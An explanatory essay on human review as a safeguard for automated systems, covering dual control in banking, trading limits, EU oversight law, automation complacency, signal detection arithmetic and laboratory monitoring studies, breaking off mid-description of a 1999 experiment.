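# Human review as a safeguard for automated systems, and how reliably people catch errors

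## How human review became a safeguard

In human review, a person must approve, correct or reject a system's output before it takes effect. Engineers often call this keeping a human in the loop. Banks, hospitals and public offices let automated systems do consequential work on the condition that a person reviews it. The practice began before automation, with one person checking another's work.

A company payment is about the simplest example of human review. One employee enters the payee, account number and amount on the bank's website, and the payment waits until a second employee has checked and released it. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), which explains this control to business customers of the American bank Citi, calls the first employee the maker and the second the checker. Maker-checker, dual control and the four-eyes principle are all banks' names for the rule that every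 transaction needs both people.

Suppose accounting software takes over the maker's job and draws up the payments from incoming invoices. The checker's screen looks much as it did before, but she is now reviewing a machine's work. She is a human in the loop, because the payments wait for her approval. If the company then lets the software send the payments as well, while she watches a running list and can halt any that look wrong, she becomes a human on the loop, a person who watches a system and can intervene but whose approval it doesn't need. Payments then go out even while she is at lunch.

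The checker's actions also need precise terms. If she refuses a payment that the software proposed, or changes the amount, she overrides it. If the bank's system warns her that the payee's name does not match the account and she pays anyway, she dismisses an alert. Much of the literature, especially on hospital prescribing software, calls this second act an override too. This is confusing because an override blocks or replaces what the machine proposed, while an alert dismissal goes ahead despite the machine's warning. Frequent overrides may mean that reviewers are attentive, whereas frequent dismissals may mean that they are careless or that most of the warnings are worthless.

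### Dual control in finance

Kayhan lists four dangers that a second approver guards against: a scam that fools one employee, a criminal with a stolen password, a typing error and a dishonest member of staff. A thief who has one employee's password cannot release money with it alone, and an employee who wants to steal needs either an accomplice or a colleague who approves payments without checking them. Much of this protection comes from the rule itself, and from everyone knowing that a second person will see the payment. But the rule cannot deter typing errors, because nobody makes them on purpose, so the payment goes out wrong unless the checker notices the wrong digit.

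Checking also takes staff time, which is why Citi lets a company choose which kinds and sizes of payment need a second approval. Kayhan recommends naming at least three possible approvers for each, so that a holiday doesn't stop the business. This is guidance from a bank that wants its customers to switch the control on, and it contains no figure for how many bad payments checkers catch. (Citigroup itself sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon by mistake in 2020, under a procedure that called for three people.)

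Auditors formalised checks of this kind in the first half of the twentieth century. *Internal control* (Hay, 1993) traces how the accounting bodies of four English-speaking countries defined them, starting with the United States. In 1936 the American Institute of Accountants used the term "internal check and control" for the measures a company takes internally to safeguard its cash and other assets and to check the clerical side of its bookkeeping. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, later investigated a scandal at McKesson and Robbins, a drug company whose managers had invented a large part of its stock and sales. Partly as a result, the Institute adopted standards in 1948 that required auditors to study and evaluate a client's internal control. A year later it widened the definition to include operational efficiency and compliance with management's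 policies.

Embarrassment over one fraud was only part of the reason auditors came to rely on companies' own checks. Hay found from the accounting journals of the time that companies had grown too big for auditors to test every transaction at a bearable cost, and that the war had left audit firms short of staff. Outsiders rely on internal checks of automated systems in the same way when they stop examining each case because somebody inside is supposed to have looked.

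The profession was reluctant to take responsibility for those internal checks, and in 1958 it narrowed the auditor's main concern to accounting controls, those that directly affect the financial figures. But in 1977, after investigators found that more than 400 companies had made questionable or illegal payments totalling over $300 million, Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made the profession's own definition of internal accounting control a legal requirement for corporations. Ten years later, a national commission on fraudulent reporting found that some of the frauds it examined involved transactions that senior management controlled directly, outside the system of checks. Requiring a second signature would not prevent such frauds, and a checker who reports to the person behind the fraud is a weak safeguard.

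Hay worked from professional statements and journals, which record what auditors had to look for but not how often a checker stopped a wrong payment.

### Automatic limits on electronic trading

Dual control assumes that the second person has time to check, which stopped being true in share trading. By 2010, hedge funds and other customers were sending orders to exchanges under their brokers' identification codes, sometimes bypassing the brokers' own systems. A broker that applied no filter might not know what was being traded in its name, although it was legally responsible for all of it.

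The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted a new rule, gives a hypothetical example of what a malfunctioning trading algorithm could cost. An algorithm could place more than 1,000 orders a second. If it kept repeating an order for 300 shares at $20 and nobody detected the problem for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million. At that rate, every second a person spent working out what had gone wrong would let through another $6 million in orders. The SEC said that trading errors of this general kind happened with some regularity.

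SEC Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, requires brokers to use software that checks orders before they reach the exchange. Brokers had to comply from July 2011. Their systems must reject any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look erroneous in price or size, or that appear to duplicate earlier ones. In one of the SEC's examples, a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Other controls must stop orders that would break trading rules (for example, during a trading halt), keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems, and send surveillance staff an immediate report of each completed trade.

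One firm that commented on the draft wanted brokers to count only completed trades against the limit and to block new orders once a customer had gone over it. The SEC refused, arguing that exposure builds up so fast that the limit has to count orders as they are entered. It conceded that some trading strategies complete only a small share of their orders, and it allowed brokers to discount open orders if they keep testing the model they use to set the discount.

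The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) shows most clearly how much room the rule leaves for a human check, though it gives the views of the agency's staff and does not bind the commission. A floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person may rely on manual checks. If any electronic system is used in executing the trade, the controls must be automatic. A broker also may not let a bad order reach the exchange and then try to cancel it before it trades.

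For the trader, the limit is a hard block, which the user cannot override, rather than a soft block, which is a warning the user may dismiss. Human judgement now goes into setting the limit, where there is time for it, instead of into checking each order. Someone at the broker studies the customer's business and finances and sets the limit. Someone may raise it after it has started blocking orders, provided that the broker's procedures allow this and the broker records the reasons. The firm must review the whole arrangement at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify it. However, a badly chosen limit will let through thousands of bad orders without anyone seeing them. The rule also depends on firms building the controls properly, and the SEC (2013) brought its first enforcement case under the rule against Knight Capital, which had not done so.

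### People and machines in safety-critical work

Designers of aircraft, weapons and industrial plants came to human review differently. They first asked which parts of a job a person should do.

The classic answer to how people and machines should divide work comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues wrote for the US National Research Council. The report listed what each did better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, reasoning from particular cases to general ones, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, computing, and doing many things at once. Engineers used Fitts's list to divide work by giving each function to whichever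 did it better. Under this method, the machine flies the level cruise or holds the boiler's temperature, and the person stays to handle whatever calls for judgement.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, thinks people expect too much of the method. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes it as a common but flawed assumption that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. Drawing on the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, the EDPS explains that the combination can do worse because the person slows down a fast system, human bias makes its decisions less consistent, and the system's speed leaves the person too little time to think. Fitts's list compares people and machines one task at a time and leaves out how a person's judgement changes when a machine has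 already supplied an answer.

The US Air Force's two-person rule for nuclear weapons is much closer to the bank's rule. It exists to keep any one person from launching a weapon, whether by accident or from malice. In a Minuteman missile crew, both officers must agree that a launch order is valid by comparing its code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. Each officer also holds one of two launch keys, which they must turn at the same moment in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule is stricter than maker-checker because each officer compares the codes personally, whereas the checker of a payment looks at finished work and may simply trust the colleague who did it. The locks and switches prevent either officer from acting alone, but they cannot ensure that both compare the codes carefully.

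Cockpits and control rooms moved towards having one person watch a machine. A pilot who sets an altitude and heading on the autopilot stops moving the controls and starts watching instruments. An operator in a power station or on a pipeline does much the same with dozens of automatic controllers at once. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called this supervisory control. The operator gives a computer occasional instructions and continually receives information from it, while the computer does the moment-to-moment controlling.

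In 1978, writing about remotely operated underwater vehicles, Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. In shortened form, the levels are:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by setting out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it.
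5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only on request.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if its program calls for that.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, does it, and determines whether to tell the person.

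At level 5 of the scale, human review, the system waits for a person to act, whereas at level 6, a human on the loop, it proceeds unless the person intervenes. An absent reviewer is therefore a nuisance at level 5 but a danger at level 6. An inattentive reviewer who approves whatever appears is a danger at both levels. The scale doesn't capture this problem because it sorts systems by who may act, not by how well anyone is watching.

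### Two different assumptions

Both traditions end with a person giving approval, but they are different safeguards because they make different assumptions about the system that person is reviewing.

A clerk who checks another clerk's work is reviewing something she could have done herself, produced at about the speed she can read it. Her colleague knows she will look, which gives him a reason to be careful or honest, and neither can steal without the other's help. Most of these advantages disappear when a machine does the work. Software does not behave better because someone will check it, and there is no collusion to prevent. Human review can then help only by detecting errors, which was already the only way dual control protected against typing errors.

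Errors are also harder to catch when a machine makes them. The machine may produce far more than one person can read. It may be right so often that the reviewer goes weeks without seeing an error, and it may rely on calculations she cannot repeat. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that designers install automatic control because it outperforms the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working.

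Having a person check a machine does have an advantage over having one clerk check another, because a person and a machine are likely to make different mistakes, while two clerks with the same training may miss the same ones. A reviewer who knows something the system was never given, such as that a supplier went out of business last week, can catch an error the system could not. But she has to form her own view, because her review adds nothing if she starts from the machine's output and looks no further.

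### Human review in European law

Legislators took up the safeguard when automated systems began to decide about credit, jobs and benefits. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, the rules for a decision depend partly on whether a person is involved. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the organisation must still let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

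Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A lender could therefore have an employee approve every output of an automated process and argue that the article no longer applied. The Court of Justice of the EU weakened that argument in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) interpret the judgment to mean that a decision counts as automated if the automated score was decisive, even if someone at the bank had real power to decide otherwise.

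The AI Act of 2024 instead makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems, a class that includes many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Researchers use the term for giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves relative to other evidence. Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

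The Act brings back the four-eyes principle for one technology, systems that identify people remotely by their bodies, for instance by matching faces from a street camera against a watch list. Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work, which includes many of the uses where a false match would do the most harm. Separate checks matter because two officers who look at the same suggested match may make the same mistake for the same reason, unless each of them compares the faces afresh.

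These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For systems inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

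Once the duties apply, regulators will have to distinguish real oversight from a show of it. The EDPS defines two terms that can help, while stating that it is not interpreting the law. Oversight is meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and is more than a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. It is effective when it has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm or making outcomes fairer. Drawing on an interdisciplinary study by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS names four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer needs a means to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role.

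The last two conditions depend more on the employer than on the software. Polish employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had heavy caseloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, many employees worked under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy and passed the notices on without proper review. Someone who inspected only the software or the job description would have found human oversight in both cases. The EDPS chose these examples to illustrate its point, so they don't show how common such arrangements are. They do support the policy scholar Ben Green's 2022 criticism that requiring oversight can make a flawed system seem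 respectable without making it safer.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the duty about automation bias can be enforced. To their knowledge, it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but several known causes depend on the deployer, including reviewers' workload, tiredness and how far they must answer for results. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual is not enough if it changes nobody's behaviour, because the same article requires oversight to be effective. A provider might still read the duty as requiring only a warning, and the phrase "enable awareness" gives that reading some support. Laux and Ruschemeier would also extend the duty to deployers, as far as deployers control the causes.

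Proof would still be difficult. Courts can establish a state of mind such as awareness, as they do with criminal intent, but a single wrong approval rarely shows bias, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Showing bias usually takes many decisions or an expensive experiment that re-creates the working conditions. It also requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and often nobody does. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers it unfair if women's selection rate falls below 80 per cent of men's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. A reviewer who lets the list stand may have deferred to the system, or may have looked at the twenty applications and judged the outcome fair.

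A provider worried about liability could also design its system to cast doubt on its own results, so that reviewers reject more of them, including correct ones. This would harm the deployer and applicants who lose a loan or a job that the system had rightly proposed for them. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, not only to automation bias. They expect expert testimony about the conditions of review to be the most practical evidence in court. An expert could examine what the reviewers had been told about automation bias and check time stamps to see how long they spent on each decision.

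## Why a reviewer misses rare errors

When an automated system is good, its reviewer hardly ever sees an error, and no employer can change that. Psychologists have studied how this affects reviewers' skill and attention. Signal detection theory implies that even a reviewer whose skill and attention never weaken will let most errors through once they are rare enough, and that she may be right to do so.

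### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants run by automatic controllers. Designers who saw operators as unreliable tried to automate as much as they could, which left operators with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. These included watching the controllers and taking over when they failed. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at this kind of watching, and that automation takes away the practice they need for taking over.

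People find it hard to keep watching when little happens. Bainbridge concluded from the psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators do not closely monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants traditionally made operators log readings to keep their attention, but Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer can just as easily tick a box to confirm that she has compared a payment with its invoice when she has not.

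Taking over is also hard because operators may be out of practice. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners overshoot and send it swinging around the target. After a long spell of only watching, experienced operators may perform like beginners, and they will struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also lack an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to build one, but there is no time for that in an emergency. An emergency also calls for more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

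A loan officer who spends three years approving a system's credit assessments loses practice at assessing applicants in much the same way, although she at least learned the work before the system arrived. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. She concluded that the systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice on the job. Some operators seem to have felt this loss of skill. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

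Even a skilled and alert reviewer may be unable to check the decision itself. If designers can fully specify the rules for a decision, a computer will apply them faster than a person can, to more variables and with more exact criteria, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following them. Operators can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. But if the computer is used because it outperforms them, they have no sound basis for preferring their own view when they disagree with it. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. She argued that if operators must monitor the details, the computer has to use methods and a speed they can follow, even where another method would be technically more efficient.

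This part of Bainbridge's argument is weaker for work that is easier to check than to do. Someone who could never draw up a timetable for a whole school can see immediately that a timetable puts one teacher in two rooms at the same time. Her paper is an argument based on other people's experiments and on experience in industrial plants. She gave no figures for how often operators miss a failure or how fast their skill fades, though researchers have since measured losses of skill in working systems.

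### How attention moves elsewhere

Unlike Bainbridge's operators, who had too little to do, most reviewers have other work. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey built their explanation around this in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They reviewed research on automation complacency and automation bias, which psychologists had usually studied separately. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is the problem named in the AI Act. They concluded that the two overlap and that both depend on how people allocate their attention.

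Suppose a checker has forty payments to release while her phone is ringing and a report is due at noon. Opening each invoice leaves less time for the phone and the report. The payment system has been right for months, so she has seen no benefit from checking invoices, whereas people complain when she neglects the phone. She starts to skim the invoices. Nearly all the payments are correct, so nothing bad happens, and each uneventful day makes skimming seem more reasonable. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. If she then discovers a serious error, her trust in the system drops sharply and recovers slowly.

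An inattentive reviewer may never open the invoice, or she may look at it without really comparing it with the payment. Checking her computer's records would reveal only the first of these failures.

In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the bank's screening program fails to notice that a supplier's account number has changed, and the checker does not notice either. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice from the machine, as when the system proposes paying $54,000 on an invoice for $45,000 and the checker approves it with the invoice open in front of her. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both errors to automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, instead link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. They studied how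 people respond to the first failure after a long run of correct performance. The first failure matters most in a reliable system, because a reviewer who has already seen one is more suspicious.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't cure it. It appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, which suggests giving reviewers fewer other duties. But Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, proposed that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when the workload falls, so someone with almost nothing to do has less attention available when a failure comes. A reviewer with no other duties would then also be at risk. Both explanations may be right, the first for busy reviewers and the second for idle ones, but an employer who acts on the wrong one could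 make review worse.

### Signal detection theory

Both explanations treat a miss as a lapse of attention. Signal detection theory shows how misses arise without any lapse.

Signal detection theory represents a reviewer's suspicion of each output as a number. For correct outputs, the numbers form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For wrong outputs, they form a curve of the same shape with a higher average. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages. At d′ = 0, wrong outputs look exactly like correct ones. The curves overlap at any realistic sensitivity, so some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The reviewer therefore sets a threshold, called the criterion, c. She overrides every output whose number exceeds it and approves the rest.

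Let h be the share of errors she catches and f the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides, which are her false alarms. If Φ(x) stands for the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

h = Φ(d′ − c) and f = Φ(−c).

Lowering the criterion raises both the hit rate, h, and the false-alarm rate, f. To catch more errors without more false alarms, the reviewer needs greater sensitivity, which might come from better information, more time or closer attention.

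The best criterion depends on the prevalence of errors, e, which here is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, and on the cost of each kind of mistake:

c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − e)/e × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) ].

Suppose a reviewer has d′ = 2 and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. If half the outputs are wrong, the logarithm is zero and her best criterion is 1. She catches 84 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 16 per cent of the correct outputs. If only 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, the expression in square brackets rises to 99 and her best criterion to 3.3, at which she catches about 10 per cent of the errors. Her sensitivity is the same, but she demands much stronger evidence because a slightly suspicious output is now far more likely to be correct. Experiments that vary prevalence test whether people adjust in this way.

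However, misses and false alarms usually differ in cost. Wrongly stopping a payment may mean an apology and a day's delay, while releasing a fraudulent one may lose the whole sum. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion at 1 per cent prevalence falls to 1.8. The reviewer then catches about 58 per cent of errors and overrides 3.6 per cent of correct outputs. The table applies each criterion to 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and gives costs in units of one false alarm.

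| Reviewer's criterion | Errors caught, of 100 | Correct outputs overridden, of 9,900 | Wrong outcomes, of 10,000 | Cost per output if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 (best at 50% prevalence, equal costs) | 84 | 1,571 | 1,587 | 0.19 |
| 1.8 (best at 1%, a miss costs 20) | 58 | 356 | 398 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 (best at 1%, equal costs) | 10 | 5 | 95 | 0.18 |

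With the criterion of 1.8, review raises the share of wrong outcomes from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent but cuts the expected cost from 0.20 to about 0.12 per output. About six in seven of this reviewer's overrides reverse correct outputs. A manager who looked only at that figure might tell her to stop overriding outputs, which would lose the company money.

These figures apply when she replaces every error she catches with the right answer and every mistaken override produces a wrong outcome. If an override only sends the case to a colleague for a second look, a false alarm wastes only a few minutes, so she should override much more readily.

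### When review reduces errors

Without review, the share of wrong outcomes is e. With review, it is e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f, which adds the errors the reviewer misses to the correct outputs she spoils. Review therefore lowers the number of wrong outcomes only if

e·h > (1 − e)·f.

If a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if the share of errors she catches is more than nine times the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides. The required ratio rises to 99 when the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and to 999 at 0.1 per cent. At a 1 per cent error rate, a reviewer who catches 58 per cent of errors adds errors overall if she overrides more than about 0.6 per cent of correct outputs. If the system improves while her catch and override rates stay the same, she may start to add more errors than she removes.

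The requirement is easier to meet when a miss costs more than a false alarm. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, review lowers expected cost if the inequality holds after multiplying the left side by the cost of a miss and the right side by the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the required ratio at an error rate of 1 per cent falls from 99 to about 5, which the reviewer in the example exceeds with a ratio of 16.

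The condition also covers inattention. A reviewer who overrides outputs at random, perhaps to look diligent, overrides wrong and correct ones at the same rate, so h equals f. She can reduce the number of wrong outcomes only if the system is wrong more than half the time. A reviewer who carefully examines a random third of the outputs and approves the rest divides both h and f by three. This doesn't change whether the inequality holds, but it cuts her benefit or harm to a third.

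### Adding a second checker

Organisations often respond to misses by adding another reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 42 per cent of errors, about 18 per cent will get past both, but only if their misses are independent, meaning that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder than average for the second to catch.

Two reviewers often miss the same errors, so adding a second reviewer can prevent far fewer errors than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Suppose that 40 of every 100 errors leave no trace on the screen that both reviewers use, and that each reviewer misses those 40 and 2 of the remaining 60. Each reviewer misses 42 errors, but together they miss the same 40 and almost none of the others. The second reviewer therefore prevents about 2 errors, not the 24 expected if their misses were independent. Citigroup's three approvers gave little more protection than one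 because they shared a mistaken belief about how their payment software worked. Reviewers may also relax because they know about each other, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

A reviewer who starts from the system's answer is influenced by it, so testing how well she judges cases without seeing that answer will overstate how many of the system's errors she catches.

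If either of two independent reviewers can block an output, their false alarms add up. With the criterion of 1.8, they would override about 7 per cent of correct outputs, compared with 3.6 per cent for one reviewer. The expected cost per output would still fall from about 0.12 to 0.105, excluding the second reviewer's pay. They could reduce it somewhat further by both raising their criterion, since each can catch some of the errors the other misses.

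### Is it a fault to check less?

By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who stops looking may be acting sensibly. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, a false alarm costs $50 and a miss costs 20 times as much, the best possible review saves about $4 per output, or 0.08 times the cost of a false alarm. Review is then worth doing only if it takes less than $4 of her time. If the system improves until 0.1 per cent of its outputs are wrong, the best possible review saves about 9 cents per output. This tenfold improvement cuts the value of checking more than fortyfold, so a sensible reviewer would spend most of her day on something else, though she would eventually miss an error and an investigator would call her complacent.

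Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people work with automation, objected in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*. An operator who divides limited time well among several tasks will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, so missing it does not prove that the operator checked too little. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the best possible monitor would have looked and then show that the operator looked less often. But checking everything can make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with a computer's help, because operators still made every decision themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

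One reply is that the standard may need to include harm to people other than the reviewer. In *Inattention to Rare Events*, the economists Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011) modelled people who plan for different situations but can process only a limited amount of information. These people are unprepared for a situation if it is improbable, if the right action in it is unrelated to the right action in normal times, and if each person gains by acting as others do. At least the first two conditions apply to a reviewer of a reliable system, since approving thousands of good outputs teaches her little about handling a bad one. Mackowiak and Wiederholt also compared how much attention people choose to give with how much would be efficient, because the best choice for each person may not be the best for everyone. A reviewer spends her own time checking and has to face an impatient manager, while a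 customer may suffer most of the harm from a miss, so the amount of checking that is right for her can be far too little for the customer. Moray and Inagaki's point about blame still applies, since her employer set those incentives.

The reviewer may also misjudge the error rate. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, she still has about a 13 per cent chance of seeing 200 in a row with no errors. She also usually learns only of the errors she catches. Suppose she chooses the best criterion for the error rate she has observed. If she catches 58 per cent of the errors, she will estimate the rate at 0.58 per cent instead of 1 per cent and raise her criterion. She will then catch fewer errors, lower her estimate and raise her criterion again, until she settles at catching about 39 per cent. Each step is sensible given what she knows, but she is checking less strictly than the real error rate warrants.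 Telling her about errors that surface later would break this cycle.

Researchers can meet Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard when a task is simple enough for them to calculate the best possible performance. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis at Flinders University in Australia, compared people's performance with a decision aid to the best performance possible with that aid. The aid improved their sensitivity, but they stayed far below the optimum however the aid presented its judgements. They came closer to the optimum with less reliable aids, which offer less to gain. This is evidence that people use advice inefficiently, which is a different failing from looking too rarely.

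Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applied the result to data from earlier experiments. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so in that simulation high reliability did not justify looking less often. People whose automation had constant, high reliability did monitor less efficiently than others, as complacency would predict. But their efficiency improved over time, whereas growing misplaced trust should have reduced it. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring. Participants may have needed time to learn how to divide their attention.

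## Laboratory studies of people monitoring automation

Experiments can test whether automation makes people miss failures they would otherwise have caught, which an investigator cannot determine by looking back at a single missed failure. Experimenters give an automated aid to some participants and not to others, and they decide when the aid will fail. In most of these experiments, the participants are humans on the loop, with a few seconds to step in.

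### Mackworth's clock

Norman Mackworth published the earliest of these experiments, which involved no automation, in 1948. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force had wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrol missed more contacts as a watch wore on, so Mackworth built a simplified version of their task. For two hours, servicemen watched a pointer that moved one step a second round a blank clock face. About 12 times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps instead of one, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

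The double jumps were no harder to see at the end of the watch than at the start, so the decline in detection came from a change in the men. Tiredness and boredom are the obvious explanations, but part of the decline may have occurred because the men required stronger evidence before reporting a jump as they learned that fewer than 1 per cent of the steps were double jumps.

### A system whose reliability never changes

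*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people worked with an automated system in a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main task, participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, while the computer monitored the gauges for malfunctions.

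Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe this set-up in a study of 24 adults aged 19 to 43. In each ten-minute period, 16 malfunctions pushed a gauge's pointer off centre. Usually the computer detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed to detect one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the pointer and press the right key. If the participant did not do so within ten seconds of the fault starting, the gauge reset itself. Participants saw the pointer return to centre when they caught a failure, but got no signal that they had missed one.

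For some participants the computer's reliability was constant, with half of them getting a computer that caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions and the other half one that caught 9 of every 16. For the rest, reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Averaged over a whole experiment, both arrangements left people about the same number of malfunctions to catch. After 100 minutes the experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes.

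People whose system varied in reliability soon caught more than 80 per cent of its failures, while those whose system had constant reliability caught only about a third. The second group improved after the automation was shut down and they had to find every malfunction themselves, but they never reached the level of the first group.

Surprisingly, the two groups whose automation had constant reliability did equally badly, even though one group's system missed 7 of 16 malfunctions and the other's missed only 2. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistency would matter. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly encounter a device under the same conditions form a view of it early and stop revising it. On this account, a mediocre system that never changes is as dangerous as a good one, and the usual warning that better automation gets less scrutiny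 is incomplete.

If checking less was a sensible shift of attention to more useful work rather than a fault, the constant group should have been better at steering and fuel management. The researchers found no significant difference on either, though with about a dozen people in each group they could have missed a small gain. They had also told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, but added that the automation was fallible and that participants had to catch what it missed. Both groups heard the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the gap between them. They may explain some of the low detection in the constant group, since people were partly doing as they were told.

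Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This supports the view that other duties draw attention away from the machine. But the sessions lasted 30 minutes, so the result does not show that a reviewer with nothing else to do will stay alert all day. Mackworth's men also did their best work in the first half-hour.

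Two later experiments described in Parasuraman and Manzey's review extended the finding to people with relevant training. In a 1998 experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying caught more automation failures than non-pilots, although both groups showed complacency. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they had managed the traffic by hand.

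### Silent aids and wrong advice

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared the same monitoring task with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They steered with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. There were 100 such events.

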